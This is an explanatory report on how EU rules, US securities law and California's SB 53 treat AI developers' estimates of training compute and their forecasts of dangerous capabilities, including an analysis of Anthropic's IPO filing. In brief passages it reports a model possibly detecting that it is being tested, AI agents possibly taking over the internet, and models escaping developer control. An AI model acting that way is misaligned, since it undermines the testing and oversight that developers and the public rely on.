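The European Union (EU) requires AI developers to share some of their inside knowledge of their plans with a regulator. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a developer must estimate how much computation it will use to train a large model, and notify the European Commission if the total will pass a threshold. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice must also estimate when they will have a model with more dangerous capabilities than their current ones. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these duties, can check an estimate of computation within months. It may have to wait years to check an estimated date, and the developer decides much of what counts as having reached the capabilities in question.

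### What a developer must count

The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, meaning risks of harm large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

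A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate training compute before the main training run starts, since they plan these runs and reserve the chips in advance.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) examines how much a developer knows about its training compute at each stage. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and doesn't represent the Commission's position. Three to twelve months before training, while the developer is still planning its data centres, any estimate is very uncertain. In the last two weeks before training, the developer has tried out smaller versions of the model and committed its chips,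 so it can estimate total compute with high confidence. The study recommends requiring notice at this point.

The legal total includes more than the final training run. A developer that uses one model to write private training text for another must also count the computation used to generate that text, including any text it discards. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. The total is therefore closer to the computation used in the final training run than to the computation used in all of development.

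### Two ways to estimate the total

The hardware-based method works from the chips:

operations = chips × seconds × top speed × share of top speed achieved

Suppose a developer plans to use 10,000 chips for 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100, and the developer expects to achieve 40% of that. The total is 8 × 10^24 operations, 20% below the threshold.

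The architecture-based method works from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 13.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 8 × 10^24 operations.

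The architecture formula leaves out some of the work, but usually not much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. Before training, the hardware formula is more sensitive to its assumptions, because the share of top speed that chips achieve typically ranges from 20% to 60%. The estimate for the 23-day run in the example would be 4 × 10^24 operations at 20% and 1.2 × 10^25 at 60%. A developer could move its estimate across the threshold by changing only this assumption, although it should be able to learn the realistic value from its own trial runs.

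### What the 30% margin allows

Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions and uncertainties. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 can therefore be acceptable if the true total is anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, a range that extends above the 10^25 threshold. The whole range falls below the threshold only if the estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24.

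The margin has no probability attached, so it isn't a prediction interval. If 30% marks the ends of a 90% range and errors follow a bell curve, an estimate of 8 × 10^24 leaves about a 9% chance that the total will exceed the threshold. If 30% is the standard deviation, the chance is 20%. A regulator can't tell which the developer meant, so it can't test calibration.

The 30% margin also doesn't require the developer to report its median estimate. A company that expects to use 1.04 × 10^25 operations could look for a method that gives 8 × 10^24 and claim to be within the margin. That shouldn't exempt it from notifying, because the duty in the Act depends on whether the company knows it will pass the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company with an estimate below the threshold must keep monitoring its computation during training and afterwards. A company that honestly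 estimated too low will therefore correct its figure as the run goes on, and then has two weeks to give notice.

Errors in compute estimates matter little for the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B used about four times the threshold, so a 30% error would not have changed its status. Erben and colleagues note that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, or about tenfold every year and a half. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 to keep the number of regulated models manageable. Their projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 put between 25 and 2,007 models above the present threshold. That range may reflect the uncertainty accurately, but it is too wide to be much help to the AI Office in deciding how many people to hire.

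### Checking a declared total

A regulator can ask a developer for both hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of training compute and check whether they agree. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible under the Commission's existing powers to request information. But the two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest, and Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. The check is therefore much coarser than the 30% margin it would have to enforce, and it could easily miss a company that used 1.5 × 10^25 operations but declared 8 × 10^24, which is too low by a factor of 1.9.

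Comparing the two estimates is also weak against deliberate fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both formulas. If the developer halves the number of days in one and the number of tokens in the other, the two false totals will still agree. The regulator could make a third estimate from the electricity used in training, but the developer may supply that figure too. To verify the compute directly, the regulator, or someone it trusts, would need access to the hardware.

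When developers rent chips, the cloud provider has independent evidence of how many they used and for how long, because it bills for that use. These records mostly give an upper limit on training compute, since a customer may also use rented chips to run finished models or do experiments. They are less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need another government's help to obtain the records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer these records as proof of compliance.

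A developer might also hide a whole training run. Erben and colleagues propose keeping a map of large computing clusters, protecting whistleblowers, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared computation. Such performance could mean that the developer understated its total or that it found a more efficient training method.

Even with these weaknesses, the AI Office is better placed than the outsiders who estimate training costs. It can obtain a developer's estimate of the computation a run will need before the run starts. It can also obtain the total afterwards, because the Act requires developers to document the computation they used. If it kept both figures for every run, it could work out how far each developer's estimates tend to miss and in which direction. Nobody has such a record for training costs in dollars. Leading runs typically last two to four months,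 so errors would appear far sooner than they do in railway projects.

### Benchmark forecasts that soon come due

Developers can also forecast capabilities over a few months, and these forecasts can affect their duties under the AI Act. A company whose model passes the threshold may argue that the model still doesn't pose systemic risks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company should support this argument with what it knows about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark scores. The company has an incentive to forecast low scores, because the Commission may then release it from the extra duties.

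The Commission can compare the forecast with the results after training. It can withdraw the exemption if the facts change substantially, or if the information behind its decision turns out to have been substantially incorrect, incomplete or misleading. A sincere forecaster who proves badly wrong can therefore lose the exemption. This isn't a punishment for the error, because the model only returns to the rules that would have applied had the forecast been right.

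Erben and colleagues also mention a proposal to test forecasting skill directly. Before the main training run, a developer would predict how its model will score on certain tests, and the regulator could impose further requirements if the predictions were poor. Suppose one developer gives an 80% range of 40% to 55% for a hacking test, another gives 30% to 75%, and both models score 70%. Under the interval score, the narrow range receives a penalty of 165 points (15 for its width and 150 for missing by 15), while the wide one receives 45. A single miss would be little evidence that the first developer was usually overconfident.

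The developer usually influences the test result as well as the forecast, because a model's score depends on how hard the testers work to bring out its abilities. A company that will be penalized for missing its forecast has a reason to stop trying once the score reaches the predicted range. In a test of dangerous abilities, stopping early would be worse than a bad forecast. An outside evaluator would have less reason to do so.

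### When the next tier will arrive

The longer forecasts come from the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind it. Companies that sign the chapter adopt a safety framework, which explains how they will manage systemic risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For most of these risks, the company defines systemic risk tiers based on what a model can do. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

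Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), signatories must estimate, for each risk with tiers, when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they don't have to. They must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

A company might write that it expects to reach its third tier for cyberattacks between 2027 and 2029, assuming that its computing power keeps growing, and that it is unsure how well benchmarks predict real attacks. This would probably comply, but a reader couldn't tell how likely the company thought it was to reach the tier before 2027. If the company instead gave a 10% chance of reaching it by June 2027, 50% by June 2028 and 90% by the end of 2030, the AI Office could eventually score the forecast.

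The choice of percentile also affects safety planning. Suppose the company needs a year to build the protections its third tier calls for. If it starts a year before its median date, there is a 50% chance that the model will be ready before the protections. If it starts a year before the date by which it gives the model a 10% chance of being ready, that risk falls to 10%. "Reasonably foresee" could refer to either date, so a company that names only one should state which it means. The earlier date is more useful for planning protections.

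### Grading a company that writes its own test

Signatories give the AI Office every framework in full within five business days of approving it. They must normally reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and every update must include a log of what changed and why. The AI Office will therefore be able to see if a company estimates in three successive frameworks that the next tier is two years away.

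It is less clear what the Office should conclude. The company may have been biased towards late or early dates, or it may have delayed a training run for commercial or safety reasons. It may also have changed the definition of the tier. The log would record the new definition, but it would no longer be clear whether the old forecast was right. The company also does much of the testing that determines whether a model has reached a tier. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers some protection against generous self-assessment, since signatories must send the AI Office their evaluation results with random samples of the model's answers, and must generally give outside evaluators access to models after release.

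The AI Office could get a checkable answer every year by asking companies for the probability that each tier will be exceeded in the next 12 months. With ten companies and four risks each, it would collect 40 forecasts a year. It might eventually learn whether the industry as a whole expected dangerous capabilities to arrive later than they did, but it would learn very little about any single company from four forecasts a year.

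The Code gives past accuracy a small role when signatories decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They must add a safety margin, and may need to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when setting it. A company whose past assessments understated the risks would then need a wider margin. This provision covers assessments of models and doesn't explicitly cover timelines, but a company could reasonably treat its timelines in the same way.

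In the reports they file on each model, signatories must also describe how they intend to develop it over the next six months and how the capabilities of more advanced models may differ. These descriptions are only high-level, but the AI Office could compare them with later models without waiting for a model to reach the next tier.

### Why the public may not see the dates

Companies don't have to publish their full frameworks, only a summary where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The expected date of a more capable model is commercially sensitive, since a rival could use it to time its own release. A published framework with no timeline therefore isn't evidence that the company ignored the duty, because the timeline may be in the version it sent to the AI Office.

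The dates that companies announce voluntarily are a poor substitute for required estimates. For example, a reader can't tell from OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 when the company expects its models to exceed a particular risk tier for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Companies are probably more candid when their estimates are confidential. A company that had to publish a date might worry about moving its share price or alarming its customers. But confidentiality prevents researchers from checking the estimates, so any pressure to be accurate has to come from the AI Office or from within the company.

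### Pooling forecasts without names

The Code lets signatories consider forecasts and surveys that they produce with other developers. On 27 March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets companies that have signed, discussed pooled, anonymised forecasts. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could support risk assessment. Such information could also improve the timelines, and signatories have committed to make their best efforts to gather evidence for the timelines after releasing a model.

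Pooling many people's forecasts and averaging them usually cancels some of their errors, and a company that knows its name won't appear has less reason to worry about what investors or rivals will think. But if nobody scores the forecasts, a company gains nothing by spending a month on its forecast rather than ten minutes. It can't build a reputation for accuracy or find out whether its forecasts are usually early or late.

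Companies may still have a reason to misreport their forecasts when answers are anonymous, because a regulator may act on the combined result. Suppose four of nine companies forecast 2027, one forecasts 2028 and four forecast 2029. The average and the median are both 2028. If one company that believes 2027 answers 2047 in the hope of delaying new rules, the average moves to about 2030 and the median to 2029. The median limits how far one company can move the result, but several companies with the same interest could still move it a long way.

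A pooled forecast must also specify whose model it covers. If each of five companies has an independent 20% chance of exceeding a tier next year, the chance that at least one will is 67%. A regulator preparing for the first such model needs the 67% figure, while Measure 1.1(2)(c) concerns each company's own 20%. The companies would also have to agree on a common tier, since one developer's third tier may be another's second. And a company that copied the pooled date into its framework would be hiding what it knows about its own next model, which the AI Office can't learn anywhere else.

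An independent organization could remove some of these problems by recording who gave each forecast but publishing only the combined figures. It could score the forecasts as models reached the tiers, send each company its own results privately, and publish the calibration of the whole group. The companies would get feedback without public embarrassment, but it would take years to get much of it, and they would have to trust the organization with their plans.

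### What the Commission can fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, the maximum would be about $138 million. Article 101 of the Act allows these fines only for intentional or negligent violations, which include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information as well as breaking the Act's main duties.

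A company that fails to notify the Commission of a model above the computation threshold has broken a duty in the Act itself. There is little reason to penalise a company that carefully estimated 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations, monitored the run, and gave notice within two weeks of learning that the total would be 1.04 × 10^25. But a company cannot use its original estimate as a defence if its engineers could see in the first month that the total would pass the threshold and nobody told the Commission.

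The timeline duty has a weaker legal basis because it appears only in the Code, which is voluntary. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta would stay out. A company that doesn't sign must still manage systemic risks under the Act and show the Commission how it does so, but it has not committed to estimating when it will reach the next tier. A non-signatory can expect more requests for information, and the Commission can take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. These are modest reasons to sign, so a burdensome enough timeline duty might lead some companies to leave the Code, as the lawsuits led AECOM to leave traffic forecasting.

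If a signatory estimates that it will reach its next tier in 2029 but reaches it in 2027, the Commission probably couldn't fine it for the error alone. The company only had to give a date it could reasonably foresee, and a recital in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes information about future developments as "subject to change". The company would have met its commitment if it explained its assumptions and updated them when they failed.

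If the company had instead picked 2029 without any analysis, it would have failed to justify its estimate, and the Commission might treat that as negligence when judging whether the company had managed its risks properly. The case would be strongest against a company that told the AI Office 2029 when its own planning documents showed 2027. The recital allows for plans that change later, but it does not excuse misreporting existing plans. Like the low traffic forecast for Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel, those documents would be evidence whichever date proved right.

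The Commission would have to find that evidence, though. It can formally request documents under the Act, and a company that gives a misleading answer is more clearly exposed to a fine than one that put a misleading date in a voluntary framework. An employee might also come forward. Signatories to the Code undertake to promote a healthy risk culture, and one sign of this listed in the Code is that they don't retaliate against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

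A wrong timeline can lose a company money even if it is never fined. Signatories may not release a model until they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If a company plans to finish its protections in 2029 but develops the model that needs them in 2027, it may have to hold back a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Predicting too early a date costs less, since the protections are simply ready before they are needed. The company therefore has a reason to plan for an early date, but it can do so privately while reporting a later one.

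The AI Office is unusually well placed to notice when a company gives investors an earlier date than it gives the regulator, because it can compare the company's confidential framework with its prospectus.

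## American liability for company statements about AI costs and timelines

Investors who lose money on Anthropic's shares can sue over its prospectus in an American court, and the company could lose far more in such a suit than the European Commission could fine it. American law is lenient towards most company forecasts. Congress gave them special protection in 1995, but that protection doesn't cover companies selling shares to the public for the first time.

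### The safe harbour

In the early 1990s, a company whose shares fell after a missed forecast could expect a lawsuit, and executives complained that this discouraged them from forecasting at all. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and plans for new products.

The safe harbour protects a company that labels a statement as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the actual result differ. A company that gives no such warning is still protected unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading.

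Because either condition is enough, several federal appeals courts have held that good warnings protect a forecast even if the speaker didn't believe it. One of them, the Ninth Circuit, covers California, where most leading AI developers are based. A chief executive there who privately expected some capability in 2040 could tell shareholders to expect it in 2030, attach good warnings, and owe them no damages. An internal estimate that contradicts the published one might not help these investors, though it would be strong evidence in an Australian court.

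Protection then depends largely on how good the warnings are. In 2004 another appeals court allowed a suit against the medical company Baxter to continue because the court couldn't yet tell whether Baxter had disclosed the risks Baxter itself thought most important. Courts have also refused to protect companies that warned something might happen when they knew it already had.

The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, can still act against a protected forecast. The safe harbour also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The usual justification is that investors have no record of past forecasts by which to judge a new company.

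An IPO also brings stricter liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors need only show that the company's registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, had a material error or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to show that the company lied. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, so its theoretical maximum liability to the buyers is about $81 billion.

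Investors can't recover anything they paid above the offer price. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the opening price on 19 November as $111.50. Someone who bought at that price and later sold at $60 would lose $51.50 a share but could recover at most $23. The Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case against the software company Slack that investors must also prove their shares came from the offering. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so people who bought on the exchange might be unable to prove this.

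Companies going public still have some protection for their forecasts. An SEC rule from 1979 protects a forecast in a registration statement unless an investor shows that the company made it without a reasonable basis or in bad faith. This standard is close to the Australian test in the toll-road cases. Judges have also long held that specific warnings next to a forecast can keep it from misleading investors.

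### When an opinion misleads

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained how Section 11 applies to statements of opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused the company of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought Omnicare shares sued.

The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it proves wrong, but investors can still sue on three grounds. The first is that the company didn't hold the opinion. The second is that the opinion includes a false fact, as when a company says it believes its televisions have the sharpest picture because it uses a patented technology, when it has no such technology. The third is that the company left out facts about how it formed the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable reader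 would assume, as in the Court's example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but hasn't consulted a lawyer.

The third ground is the most useful against sincere but careless forecasters. If a company writes "we believe our next model will cost $2 billion to train", a reader will assume that somebody calculated the figure. If an executive guessed it, the sentence could be misleading even if the executive believed it and the model did cost $2 billion.

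The Court also limited this ground by saying that a company doesn't have to reveal every fact that weighs against its opinion, because readers know that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence. If one engineer had predicted a cost of $3 billion in a memo, leaving that out probably wouldn't make the $2 billion figure misleading, but it might if the memo came from the whole team responsible for the estimate.

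### Tesla's dates and Apple's prototype

In August 2017 Tesla said its preparations were on track to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. In the last seven working days of December it made 793. Shareholders claimed Tesla's managers had known in August that the automated production line was far behind schedule. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit in 2021. The court treated "on track" as part of the production goal, so the safe harbour covered the phrase, although an ordinary reader might have taken it as a report on the factory's current progress.

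Tesla shareholders brought a similar suit in 2023, claiming that the company had misled them about how well its self-driving technology worked and how soon it would be ready. The suit covered statements going back to February 2019, when Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said he was certain the self-driving software would be "feature complete" that year. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in September 2024 but let the shareholders amend it. She held that the law protected statements about Tesla's plans, and that the shareholders hadn't shown that various safety claims were false when Tesla made them.

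Other shareholders sued Tesla in Texas in August 2025, after passengers filmed driving errors during its first public robotaxi trial. They claimed that Tesla had overstated how well the cars could already drive. The safe harbour doesn't cover statements about the present.

The suit over Apple's voice assistant, Siri, also concerns what existed when the company made its statements. In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a version of Siri that could use personal information from a user's messages and apps. It postponed the features in March 2025, and shareholders sued in California that June. They claimed that Apple had no working prototype when it announced the features and couldn't reasonably have expected to deliver them with the 2024 iPhones. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the same month that the demonstration had used real, working software.

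The two sides therefore disagree about whether Apple had a prototype in June 2024. Apple looks like an optimistic forecaster if it had one, but the shareholders have a much stronger case if it didn't, because the announcement implied that it did.

Such evidence is hard for American shareholders to get. In a fraud suit, they must set out facts that strongly suggest the speaker knew the truth, but the 1995 law generally stops them from demanding internal documents until a judge has ruled on whether the complaint is adequate. In practice, they therefore depend on leaks and former employees. Investors in Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel might never have seen AECOM's emails under such a rule.

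### The SEC's cases

The SEC has concentrated on companies that exaggerated the AI they already had.

| Company | What it claimed | What the SEC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | It chose investments by applying machine learning to clients' data | It didn't have this ability | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | It couldn't support the claim | $175,000 penalty, March 2024 |
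| Presto Automation, which sells ordering systems to restaurants | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Order without a penalty, January 2025 |
| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed online purchases | Contract workers did nearly all of them by hand | SEC suit and criminal charges against the founder, April 2025 |

An investigator could have checked each of these claims on the day the company made it, for example by counting how many purchases Nate's workers completed. None of the cases involved a late product or a missed date. Prosecuting these companies may make statements about existing AI more honest, but it gives a forecaster little reason to widen a range or move a date.

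A company can also make a forecast seem more credible by lying about the present. If Nate's investors believed that software already handled most purchases, a forecast of rapid growth at little extra cost would have seemed reasonable. Proving that the automation rate was false would have been much easier than proving that a growth forecast was dishonest.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. It filed the public version on 26 October, added third-quarter results on 2 November and set the offering price on 18 November. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the registration took effect the same day. The offering is therefore complete, and Section 11 applies to the final document, which Anthropic filed on 19 November.

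Contracts provide the firmest numbers about the future. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic expects to have all the computing capacity it ordered from SpaceX's AI business in December 2026, and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on. Investors will be able to check both the amount and the month.

According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in every version from June to October. In November, the company put its fixed commitments at $895.4 billion and estimated that arrangements without fixed amounts could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. It gave no probability for that range, so nobody could use it to measure the company's calibration.

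These figures cover what Anthropic has agreed to buy, which may differ from what it will need. Anthropic warns investors that it may not secure enough computing power. It also warns that its computing costs are largely fixed while its revenue depends on usage, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

The filing is much vaguer about single training runs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) quotes its warning that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed" and its statement that runs can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. "Many millions" could describe a run costing $20 million or $2 billion. Such a phrase would be hard to prove false, and an investor couldn't use it to estimate how much one failed run would reduce profits.

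Anthropic is just as vague about the pace of progress. In the November filing, the company says it may soon reach its safety policy's threshold for AI that sharply accelerates AI development, though it hasn't found that any current model has passed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Readers can't tell whether "soon" means next month or 2028.

This threshold matters to shareholders as well as to safety researchers. The newsletter thezvi, which examined the filing, describes using AI to build better AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes that the company says it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. To value that plan, investors need a date or a probability for reaching the threshold.

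Amodei has been more specific outside the filing. In September he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This doesn't conflict with the filing's statement about reaching the threshold in the safety policy, because that is a different event. But readers can check in September 2027 whether his warning came true, and there is no date on which they could do the same for the filing's statement.

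Anthropic's financial projections also became public outside the filing when Reuters reported in August, citing sources, that the company expected 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion (CNA, *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*, 2026). Companies going public seldom include projections in a prospectus, where the safe harbour doesn't cover them. They usually share them with the banks' analysts, so ordinary investors may see them only if someone tells a reporter.

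The filing is more informative about the limits of Anthropic's knowledge. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that, in the draft Reuters reviewed, Anthropic called a model's possible ability to detect that it is being tested a "significant limitation" on safety testing. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning that new capabilities may remain undiscovered until after a model's release. Under *Omnicare*, such disclosures help the company as well as investors, because if Anthropic says it believes a model is safe enough to release, they make it harder to accuse the company of hiding weaknesses in the testing behind that belief.

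Risk warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Length alone is weak evidence that Anthropic was either candid or defensive. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a great many risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

On the first day of trading, Amodei said Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If the company keeps this pledge, a missed date may reflect a deliberate delay, as with OpenAI's pauses.

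### California's rule on catastrophic risk

Investors can sue only over statements that cost them money. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects the public more directly. It bars developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

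The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity doesn't excuse a careless claim. As under the European rules, this exception would protect a careful forecast that proved wrong, but not one that contradicted the developer's own internal estimate.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek it, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers face the ban but not the fine. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine would hardly deter a company of that size, though the publicity might.

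SB 53 covers only what developers say about catastrophic risk, so a false training cost or an exaggerated claim about when AI will automate office work would normally fall outside it. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. But unlike the European code, SB 53 doesn't require them to estimate when a capability will arrive, and a developer can comply by saying that dangerous capabilities "may emerge".

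### What liability did to company forecasts

Accounting researchers have studied how lawsuits affect earnings forecasts, which companies issue often and investors can check within months. In a 2001 paper, Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson compared forecasts by 523 technology and drug companies before and after the safe harbour took effect. They reported that more companies issued forecasts afterwards, and that the number of forecasts also rose. The increase was larger among companies at higher risk of being sued. They found no sign that the forecasts became less accurate or more biased.

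That suggests companies didn't use the new safe harbour to exaggerate. But the study covered only the first year after the law, when technology companies were growing fast and had plenty of good news to forecast.

Shareholders sued less often in Canada than in the United States. Stephen Baginski, John Hassell and Michael Kimbrough found in 2002 that Canadian managers forecast earnings more often, more precisely and further ahead than American managers. American managers were relatively more likely to forecast when earnings were falling, which is consistent with fear of lawsuits, because warning shareholders early gives them fewer grounds to sue. The two countries' markets also differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole difference.

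Being sued seems to make companies disclose less. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk examined 827 lawsuits over company disclosures between 1996 and 2005 and found that the companies gave investors less information afterwards. The safe harbour was in force throughout that period.

Later studies used changes in the law to isolate the effect of litigation risk, and their results conflict. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang (2018) found that companies forecast more after states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) found that companies forecast less when the risk of securities suits fell, mainly because they issued fewer warnings of bad news. Both results could be right, because the threat of a lawsuit can discourage optimistic forecasts while encouraging companies to admit early that earnings will disappoint.

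The ranges companies forecast for their earnings also seem to be skewed. In 2014 Will Ciconte, Marcus Kirk and Jennifer Tucker concluded that managers' real expectations were usually close to the top of the published range, so the midpoint was usually too low to be the company's best guess. The threat of lawsuits should have this effect, because a company may be sued for falling short of its forecast but not for beating it. But shares also tend to rise when a company beats its forecast, so managers would have a reason to forecast low even if nobody could sue.

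### Generic warnings and probabilities

Judged on the outcome alone, publishing a probability is as safe for a company as the generic warnings that lawyers often say liability encourages, and both are safer than a confident prediction. Suppose a developer's planning team gives a model a 40% chance of passing some dangerous threshold within a year. The company could publish the 40%, or say only that the model "may" pass the threshold. Neither statement will be false, whether or not the model passes it.

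If a company publishes a 40% estimate and investors obtain internal documents in which another team put the chance at 70%, they could argue that the company chose the lower number to reassure them. A statement that the event "may" happen would be consistent with both figures. The company might well defend the 40% successfully under *Omnicare*, but it would have to pay lawyers to do so, and publishing the number would have given it no legal advantage.

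Research on risk warnings partly supports the lawyers. Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu (2021) found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to judge warnings inadequate if they were longer and more standardized, which rewards companies for making them longer. But Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found that before the SEC made risk warnings compulsory in 2005, companies at greater risk of being sued updated theirs more from year to year and wrote them in plainer language.

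A generic warning can also be misleading. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, without saying that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused some. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over that warning, and the Supreme Court later declined to decide Facebook's appeal. Rulings like this give companies a reason to disclose past failures alongside their warnings, and may be why Anthropic disclosed in November that it hadn't always noticed promptly when its model development sped up. But they don't encourage companies to give the probability of a future failure.

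Liability probably isn't the main reason AI companies avoid probabilities, because they also avoid them where the legal risk is smaller. Amodei gave a date but no probability when he warned about a swarm of agents, and OpenAI gave neither a probability nor a range with its 2028 target for an automated researcher. Liability better explains why a company's prospectus would omit a date that its chief executive is willing to give elsewhere.

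The safe harbour can cover forecasts in Anthropic's future annual reports, so those reports will be a small test of whether the IPO exclusion deterred the company from making specific forecasts. If it starts giving dates or ranges for its training costs and its models' capabilities, the exclusion probably did deter it. If its warnings stay as vague as they were in November, secrecy or habit is a more likely explanation.
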